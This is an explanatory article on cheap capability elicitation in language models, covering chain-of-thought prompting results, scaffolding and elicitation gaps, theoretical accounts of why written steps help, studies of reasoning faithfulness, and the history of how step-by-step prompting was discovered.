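# Large capability gains from cheap elicitation: chain-of-thought prompting, instruction following and scaffolding

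## What elicitation means and why its gains look cheap

Elicitation, in artificial intelligence, means getting a trained model to show abilities that it has but does not use by default. Some methods are simple, such as asking a chatbot to write out its working before it answers. Others take more effort, such as connecting the model to a web browser or training it briefly on examples of good answers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for this whole range, from carefully worded requests to the use of outside tools. Several of these methods have greatly raised the scores of existing language models, for a small fraction of what the models cost to build. People disagree about why such large gains were available so cheaply, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a language model is built.

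### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | text so far). The model learns skills that nobody programs into it, such as arithmetic or French, to the extent that they help it predict text containing sums or French sentences.

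The model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again on the result. It does the same amount of arithmetic per token for hard questions as for easy ones.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, and inference takes about 2 × *N* operations per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Generating a hundred-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations, so training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about nine billion such answers.

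Larger training runs give better models because a model with more weights can learn rarer and more complex patterns, and more text provides more examples of them. The relation is steady enough that Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use training compute as a stand-in for general capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report attributes most of the past decade's progress to larger training runs, but says that recent gains have come increasingly from training after that first stage and from extra compute when the model is used.

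### From base model to working system

That first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. One example is "gpt-4-base", the raw form of GPT-4. METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced models, tested it alongside two later versions that OpenAI had trained further. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

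A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model, such as "Translate *cheese* into French". A few-shot example is a solved case inside the prompt that shows the model what the user wants, such as the line "bread: pain" placed above "cheese:". Neither changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the text is in the model's input.

Other methods do change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model that will work with radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward instead of a correct text to copy. For example, the model tries a mathematics problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right number more likely. The quality of a summary can't be checked this way, so developers ask people which of two summaries they prefer and train a second model, the reward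 model, to predict those preferences. The reward model's score then serves as the reward. Post-training means all training after the base model is finished, including the step from gpt-4-base to the GPT-4 that the public could talk to.

A scaffold, usually called a harness in 2026, is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and control flow. A simple scaffold runs code the model has written, returns any error message and prompts the model to try again. A model that works in such a loop is a language-model agent. Researchers compare these setups using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, consists of math word problems.

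Davidson and colleagues sorted the ways of improving a trained model into tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the improvements they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

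These figures are incomplete. Davidson and colleagues took their measurements from other people's papers, did not count human labour, and found that some methods make each answer about a hundred times more expensive to produce. More fundamentally, every method needs a trained model, and the gains look cheap partly because someone else has already paid to train it.

### One question, two answers

The best-known illustration is an arithmetic problem about apples from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the problem asks how many are left. The paper compares two few-shot prompts that begin with the same example question, about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. In the first prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11, and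 the model immediately answers 27. In the second, the example also shows that he starts with five balls and gets six more from the cans, which makes eleven. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

The model was not trained between the two replies, so its weights were the same, and the extra computation was a few dozen tokens of inference. The written steps are a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer.

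The improvement on the apples problem was not a fluke. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, without tuning them, and adding these to the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM is Google's) on GSM8K. Because only the prompt changed, this comparison isolates the effect of prompting better than many similar ones do. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle that one system answers with "sugar cube", while another, which reasons at length first, correctly answers "coffee bean". Those are two different systems, so the second may simply have been trained better.

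### The gap between the usual setup and the best one

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs in a given setup and how well it performs in the best setup found. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives an example. With a plain scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that the model has to fix. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%.

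How much of that gap is due to the model is debatable. The best scaffolds usually used more inference compute. Many also had knowledge of the benchmark built in, with separate prompts for finding the fault, writing a test and trying again, so they contained some of their designers' skill at fixing software.

The usual size of the gap is poorly known. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites METR's finding that on certain agent tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of agents on a benchmark for general assistants, notes that few people have measured the gap with controlled comparisons. It cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the models stable. If that holds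 generally, benchmarks are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring what each one can do.

An overhang is capability that existing models could show after a small further investment nobody has yet made. Skill at word problems was an overhang from the time a model could first solve them with written steps until someone put written steps in the prompt. Present overhangs are harder to establish because nobody has drawn them out. One participant in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, doubted that better scaffolds could raise scores on software benchmarks by more than the upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 did.

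All of this assumes that we can distinguish abilities the model already has from abilities the method adds. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a test: post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour the model could already reach more reliable, and creates one if it widens the range of behaviour the model can reach. Suppose a model finds a proof in one attempt out of fifty. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the proof was already within reach, and training that makes the model find it every time is elicitation. If the model succeeded only once in a trillion attempts, calling the proof reachable would mean very little. Where to draw the line depends partly on how many attempts the budget allows.

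Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published models, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine with which a Formula 1 team starts the season, and post-training to the adjustments that make the car faster from race to race. His own group raised one small model's average on its post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training alone. The usual objection is that post-training teaches specific skills, and in one project mathematics scores did keep improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. Lambert answers that most of that gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now does far better, which is hard to explain unless the ability was latent. He concedes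 that post-training can teach new skills and that it is difficult to know when a skill is entirely new. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty about prompts and scaffolds, since a model can also learn from the text it is given. The boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching it is therefore unclear, though least so in the apples example, where the prompt contained one solved sum and no new arithmetic.

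### Two explanations

There are two possible explanations for why researchers did not discover sooner that a model does better when it writes out its steps. The first is that nobody had thought of this simple idea, even though models had been ready for some time and anyone with access could have tried it. The second is that the technique could not succeed until models were large enough, researchers had access to them, or further training made the models respond to such prompts. In that case, many people might have had the idea earlier, or tried it and dropped it.

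The apple paper partly supports each side. For the first, the intervention was trivially easy, and the prompts needed no tuning. For the second, Wei and colleagues found that written steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Researchers had also already trained models to write intermediate steps as early as 2017, and again in 2021. Further training may have contributed too, since, as far as Wei and colleagues could tell, the GPT-3 versions in the experiments had already been trained by OpenAI to follow instructions.

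The two explanations can both be partly true, and it helps to express them in terms of dates. Let *M* be the date when suitable models became available to people who might try the technique, *P* the date when somebody published it, and *Q* the date when somebody else would otherwise have published it. The overhang lasted *P* − *M*. The publication's counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner the technique arrived because of it, is *Q* − *P*. If the idea was the only thing missing, *M* lies well before *P*, and the long wait is some reason to expect that *Q* would have been late as well. If the models were the bottleneck, *P* follows soon after *M*, and other people were probably close behind. *Q* is never observable, so estimates of it have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether several groups reported the same thing within a few months, or whether the technique works on older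 models.

### What depends on the answer

If only the idea was missing, publishing it can speed up AI a good deal, because readers need only access to a model, not a data centre. Davidson and colleagues make this point about cheap enhancements in general: very few organisations can advance the frontier through pre-training, but a much wider range of people can do so by improving an existing model, perhaps in ways its developer did not foresee. If the technique also needed larger models, publishing it brings the gain forward by a few months at most, and the pace of progress depends on the companies that train the models.

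The answer also affects how far to trust a safety test. A developer who tests a model before release learns what it can do with the prompts and scaffolds available at the time. According to *Frontier Lag*, a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. If good techniques can go undiscovered for years, a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may later pass it with no change to its weights. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the capability level that seems dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If most new techniques need new models, the danger would come mainly with the next model, which gets its own test.

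Testers can narrow the gap by working harder at elicitation, but the work is slow. When METR measured how long a task AI agents can complete, it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and put less work into the others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR treats the results as lower bounds. Testers who elicit poorly may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless, but doing it well in public shows everyone else how to get more out of the model, a drawback that came up in the LessWrong discussion of overhang.

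## How writing out the steps raises accuracy

The apples example changed only the text before the question, so the gain must come from how a model uses text it has just written. Two 2022 papers measured how large that gain could be, on models that are now long out of date.

### Worked examples in the prompt

This complete few-shot prompt follows the format that Wei and colleagues used, with one worked example and invented sums: "Q: A library has 40 books. It lends out 15 and receives 8 new ones. How many books does it have? A: The library had 40 books. It lent out 15, which left 40 − 15 = 25. It received 8, so it has 25 + 8 = 33. The answer is 33. Q: A farmer has 12 hens and buys 3 crates of 4 hens each. How many hens does he have? A:"

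The model continues from the final "A:". The most probable continuation is another worked solution, so the model writes out steps and finishes with "The answer is 24". A short program then extracts the number.

When the eight examples in the prompt showed the steps instead of only the answers, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, from 19.7% to 63.1%. The gain depended on how many steps a problem needed. PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but scored 94.1% with either kind of prompt on SingleOp, where each problem needs only one operation.

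Who wrote the examples hardly mattered for arithmetic. Google's LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps, and 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with examples by three different people. The writer mattered more on other tasks. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, the score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the writer, compared with about 50% without steps. When the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

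### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single sentence could replace the examples. One test question described a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. When the prompt ended by asking for the number of blue golf balls, the model answered 8. When it ended with "A: Let's think step by step.", the model worked out that there were 8 golf balls, of which 4 were blue.

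This version prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by the sentence, and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first, then adds the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplies the number. The sentence was the same for every task.

| Benchmark | Model | What the prompt added | Without steps | With steps | Source |
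|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | eight worked examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | eight worked examples | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| MultiArith | PaLM 540B | eight worked examples | 42.2% | 94.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | one sentence | 12.5% | 43.0% | Kojima and colleagues |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | one sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
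| MultiArith | GPT-3 | one sentence | 17.7% | 78.7% | Kojima and colleagues |

Kojima and colleagues also ran GPT-3 with eight examples that gave only answers, and it scored 15.6% on GSM8K. A single sentence that prompted steps was therefore worth far more than eight examples without them. Good worked examples still beat the sentence, at 48.7% against 40.7%, but they lost much of their value when their questions were of a different type from the test questions. (The introduction to the same paper gives PaLM's few-shot score as 58.1%. The results table gives 56.9%, which agrees with the final version of Wei and colleagues' paper.)

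Some of the gains depended on how the researchers measured the baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise GPT-3's accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With a different phrase for extracting the answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, so the large gain came from a bad baseline. The same change barely affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

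### More computation in sequence

One explanation for these gains starts with the fixed number of layers in a transformer, the kind of network behind all these models. Each layer updates the numbers stored at every position in the text at once, using the previous layer's output at that position and the earlier ones. A network with 60 layers therefore makes 60 updates in sequence to produce each token, however hard the question is.

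A network with 60 layers can make at most 60 updates in sequence in one pass. Operations that can run in parallel fit into one pass easily, but a calculation in which each operation needs the previous result may not. For example, the network can't add 6 apples to the remainder until it has subtracted 20. Once the model has written the remainder down, the next pass starts at the bottom layer with that number in its input. Writing 40 tokens therefore allows up to 40 × 60 = 2,400 updates in sequence.

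Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, formalized this intuition as theorems. Both groups study which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers and ideal weights can solve for inputs of every length *n*.

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a narrow class of problems. Li and colleagues proved that if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of digits can grow slowly with the input length, earlier work showed that the limit is TC⁰, which also allows gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Tracking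 the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles is outside AC⁰ and, by a widely held conjecture, outside TC⁰ too.

With *T* written steps, Li and colleagues proved, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can compute. One can picture each written token as recording the output of one gate for later tokens to read. Merrill and Sabharwal bounded the gain from above as well as below. Let CoT(*t*) be the set of problems a transformer can solve with *t* written steps. Let TIME(*t*) be the set that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, solves in about *t* steps, and SPACE(*s*) the set it solves with about *s* cells of memory. Then

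TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*),

and CoT(*t*) also lies inside TIME(*t*² + *n*²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The power of the transformer therefore depends on how the number of steps grows with the input:

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal, digits grow slowly with *n* | Li and colleagues, fixed digits |
|---|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ | at most AC⁰ |
| about log *n* | at most L, the problems solvable with about log *n* memory | still at most AC⁰ |
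| about *n* | every regular language, such as tracking the cups | every regular language |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | every problem that polynomial-size circuits solve |

A chain of thought about as long as the input gives a model a clear new ability, but a very short one adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which log *n* steps would help, where *n* is the input length.

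Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. The networks could manage modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, without writing out steps. The other three tasks were shuffling, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these, networks that didn't write steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks that wrote steps needed only a few layers to succeed.

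The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The claim that steps add power rests partly on unproved conjectures about complexity classes, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a slightly idealised transformer. The theorems are hard to apply to GSM8K mainly because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with dozens of layers has enough depth for a sum with two or three operations, so a lack of depth can't by itself explain why GPT-3 or PaLM got such sums wrong.

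### Fewer errors per step

The writer Gwern describes another explanation, based on reliability, in *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page on step-by-step prompting. Suppose a problem has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem with probability *pⁿ*.

If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability *p*, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 at *p* = 0.99. Writing out the steps would raise *p* because each step becomes a small, familiar task with its inputs visible. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from scale alone might take a model more than ten times larger, but gives no measurement for that.

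The model also explains why small networks gain so little. If *p* starts low, *pⁿ* stays close to zero even after a worthwhile improvement in *p*. Long problems remain hard even for good networks, because at *p* = 0.99 a network solves a fifty-step problem only about 60% of the time.

The evidence from Wei and colleagues only partly supports this explanation. They read 50 wrong solutions that LaMDA had written for GSM8K problems. In 46% of them the reasoning was nearly right, with one small slip such as a calculation error or a missing step, which is consistent with the formula. In the other 54% the model had misunderstood the problem or written something incoherent, and better execution would not have fixed those. Calculation errors caused few of PaLM's wrong answers, since redoing its arithmetic with a calculator raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

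The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as a problem gets longer. Wei and colleagues had models join the last letters of the words in a name. After seeing two-word examples, PaLM got about 99% of two-word names right, which implies *p* of roughly 0.995 per word. At that *p*, it would get about 98% of four-word names right, but it scored 63%. The model was less reliable at each step on names longer than those in its prompt.

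The two explanations are compatible. Gwern suggests that models lack a working memory and have to use their own output as one, which is close to the argument about sequential computation. He adds that people seldom show their work in the ordinary text that models learn to imitate. A model therefore tends to answer immediately unless the prompt or further training leads it to write out the steps.

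### Where written steps help and where they don't

If written steps mainly help a model carry out long calculations, they should do little for questions that involve none. To check this, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

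Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. It barely helped on datasets of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. A typical question from these datasets asks where on a river one could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, which takes some thought but no calculation.

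The clearest evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain from writing out the steps on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Several apparent exceptions in other benchmarks also involved calculation. One spatial task, for example, requires counting steps in each direction.

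Sprague and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into planning, where the model turns the question into equations or a program, and execution, which means solving them. Written steps helped mostly with execution, but less than handing the model's plan to an external solver did. The researchers also point out that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. The tiny gains outside mathematics and logic might disappear in a fair test that gave both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

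The 2022 results already showed signs of this. GPT-3's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with Wei and colleagues' worked examples, and from 68.8% to 64.6% with Kojima and colleagues' sentence. But PaLM gained on some commonsense tasks, including 15 points on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, so the pattern has exceptions.

Telling a model to think step by step adds little if the model already does so by default. By 2024, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps when they received a reasoning problem. To get answers without steps, Sprague and colleagues had to instruct models to answer immediately, and they checked that the answers came early in the output. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought without being asked. To measure one of them without its chain, researchers in 2026 had to insert an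 empty reasoning section before the model began to write. The steps may still raise such a model's scores, but a test that only adds the instruction to the prompt will not detect the gain, because the model writes out steps either way.

### Do the written steps do the work?

A model might write sensible steps and still reach its answer by some other route. Wei and colleagues tried to rule this out with three altered prompts. Their results for LaMDA on GSM8K, where it scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% with full steps, were:

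- Dots in place of steps, as many as the characters in the equation the problem needed: 6.4%.
- The steps written after the answer: 6.1%.
- Only an equation before the answer: 5.4%.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested three alternatives to writing out the steps before the answer. Two didn't help: writing dots instead, which gave the model extra tokens without content, and writing the steps after the answer, which could remind it of relevant knowledge but could not feed into the answer. Writing only an equation raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1% on an easier set of problems, but the wording of GSM8K problems was too hard to translate into an equation in one step. Asked for the total score of a table tennis player who scores 4 points in the first half and 25% more in the second, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which is also wrong arithmetically.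 With full steps, it worked out 5 points for the second half and 9 in total.

Later tests altered the reasoning that a model had already written. If the answer changed, the model was relying on the text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes truncation, which cuts the reasoning short before asking for an answer, and corruption, which puts a mistake into it. It found that corruption changed the answer much more often when the model had broken the question into smaller questions than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that reliance on the written reasoning varied a great deal between tasks and had no strong connection with how much the steps raised accuracy. Reliance was highest on two sets of algebra and logic questions, possibly because the model could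 hardly do those without steps.

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, which found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. The essay also reports that, in the same year, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the extra tokens make useful material from training easier to retrieve, regardless of their content.

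The deletion result is weaker evidence against the steps mattering than it looks, because long chains often contain repetition and rechecking. Removing any one passage may do no harm even if the calculation as a whole is necessary. The replacement result is harder to explain away, at least for that task. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are secret. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed related critical results from Apple as a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

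In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), small transformers learned to use dots in place of a readable chain of thought, but only after training on that specific task with example steps that could be done in parallel. Quanta's broader claim that dots can stand in for a readable chain of thought comes from this paper. When the training mixed dots with steps that adapted to each problem, accuracy with dots stayed at the baseline on inputs of length 12 and 14. One model passed 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with nine-tenths of the dots removed, so it was hardly using them.

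Large models have since begun to benefit from dots without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler between the question and the answer for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with published weights. The filler was dots, counting or the alphabet, and the scores rose:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
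| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Scrambled sequences helped less, filler before the question did not help, and very long filler eventually lowered scores. Another large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

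Brauer and colleagues also looked inside the networks. On the task with two facts, the first fact appeared in the network's internal state at the early dots, the second at later dots, and their sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. To check that the answer depended on the internal state at the dots, they copied that state from one question into another of the same type. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th on the list of likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

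These results fit the account of computation in sequence, because dots add positions without lengthening the sequence. A dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer. The network can do more work in parallel, but its longest possible sequence of updates is still limited by the number of layers. Brauer and colleagues' readings from the equations task agree with this. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered directly, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down, and the next step could start from it.

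## Whether chain of thought waited for the idea or for larger models

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020, and Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their chain-of-thought paper about 20 months later, on 28 January 2022. Matuschak, who counts 19 months in his public note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, reads the delay as a warning that testing models before release may not be reliable, because people learned a year and a half late that a model already in use could do far more than anyone had thought.

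That reading depends on two doubtful assumptions: that nobody knew the trick in the meantime, and that the GPT-3 of 2020 would have gained as much from it as the models of 2022 did.

### What each explanation predicts

If only the idea was missing, we would expect people to have used GPT-3 for months before anyone prompted it to write out steps. We would also expect the first person who tried to have succeeded easily, and the method to work when tried on models older than GPT-3.

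If chain-of-thought prompting instead required larger models, independent reports of it should appear within weeks of the first suitable model. Early attempts should work unreliably, and smaller or older models should gain little.

There is also a mixed case, in which some people have the idea but those who could use it haven't heard of it. To researchers in a laboratory, this would look the same as if nobody had thought of it, even if the trick had been on a public message board for a year.

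### Worked solutions before GPT-3

The idea that a machine should write out its working predates any model that could do so on request. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra questions with written solutions, and described a network trained on it to write the solution before choosing an answer. The network chose correctly from five options about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

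Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when GPT-3 appeared, had reached a similar idea in a different way. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) cites a 2016 proposal in which a trained model solves harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting tasks into parts.

Nobody could try either idea by typing a request, because Ling and colleagues' network needed its own training and Christiano's proposal had not been built. GPT-2, OpenAI's main model of 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 116 times larger and, according to Gwern, more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network.

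Gwern began testing GPT-3 through OpenAI's trial interface in June 2020, and his page on the model lists several cases in which OpenAI's tests underestimated its abilities. Adding commas to long numbers greatly improved its arithmetic because of how the model splits numbers into tokens. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper and above 70% with better prompts. It translated from French better with just the labels "French:" and "English:" than with the ten solved examples OpenAI used. Gwern concludes that prompting can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, since a bad answer may be due to a bad prompt.

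These cases favour the explanation that chain of thought waited for the idea. GPT-3's developers had missed simple improvements that an outsider could find by patiently trying prompts, so they could have missed written reasoning steps too.

### The summer of 2020

Players of a game seem to have been among the first people to get written steps out of GPT-3 in public. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that the startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, its more powerful model, in the summer of 2020, and the game offered it under the name Dragon. The game's creator, Nick Walton, said that his team had spent several weeks working with OpenAI and fine-tuning on AI Dungeon's own data (Mind Matters,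 2020), so Dragon was a version of GPT-3 with some extra training on adventure stories.

*NN Inner Monologue* reports that the game's players and early users of OpenAI's interface found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, as OpenAI's paper had reported. But it could often solve them if the user set up a conversation with a fictional character and got the character to work through the problem step by step. The conversation made a written step the most natural continuation, as solved examples later did in few-shot prompts.

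A LessWrong post from the early days of Dragon, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, illustrates how well this worked. It describes an attempt to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers by recursion, which means setting aside the first number, adding up the rest in the same way and then combining the two. The writer first asked GPT-3 to explain the method and corrected its mistakes, then ran two separate conversations, one to return the first item of the list and the other to keep the running total. The first worked very well, while the second managed simple sums but struggled with large ones, though at one point it "almost learned to carry". In a full run, the writer had to ask again twice because the model gave no usable answer.

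The author called the idea unoriginal and thought anyone patient could repeat the result in an hour. A commenter who pasted the opening question into Dragon got a muddled reply, and also reported little luck with other people's prompts. The author replied that the commenter might have given up too quickly and could have answered the model with more explanation. He admitted to someone else that finding the right prompts had not been trivial and that he had almost quit several times.

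Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, revived the story in April 2026 with "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", named after the anonymous message board. Like Gwern, he dates the invention to 2020, and he claims that the AI industry is just copying the gamers' trick. The copying is harder to establish than the date. Ling and colleagues had trained a network to write solutions three years before Dragon. Christiano says that people at OpenAI discussed the trick before they trained GPT-3, and that it appeared several times independently within two months of the model's release.

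Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and was in a position to know, but he offers no documents for the internal discussions. If he is right, OpenAI had the idea all along, and outsiders needed about two months to find it. The public record alone shows that players had found the trick within weeks of getting access to Dragon. This fits much better with the second explanation, that chain of thought waited for larger models.

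### From message boards to journals

The idea reached research papers later, in February 2021, when Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, the source of the finding about French translation. They suggested starting GPT-3's answer with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," which is nearly the sentence that Kojima and colleagues made famous in May 2022. Reynolds and McDonell demonstrated it on an arithmetic question but didn't measure it on a benchmark, and few people noticed.

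In October 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of math word problems with written solutions, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and trained GPT-3 models to produce such solutions. A month later, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or predicting what a computer program would do. Wei and colleagues released the first version of their paper two months after that. *NN Inner Monologue* also lists EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open models, among the rediscoverers.

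These discoveries were not all independent. Most of the scratchpad group worked at Google, as Wei and colleagues did, and Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers. The first version of the paper by Wei and colleagues cites Cobbe and colleagues for GSM8K and uses some of its solutions as test prompts. It also cites Reynolds and McDonell, though for the point that prompting is sensitive to wording. By late 2021 the idea was circulating among a few laboratories that read one another's papers.

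The discoveries of July 2020 are better evidence of independence, because players of a fantasy game and staff at OpenAI had little reason to discuss multiplication with each other. It is impossible to tell how many separate discoveries the players made, since posts on a message board spread quickly and rarely credit anyone.

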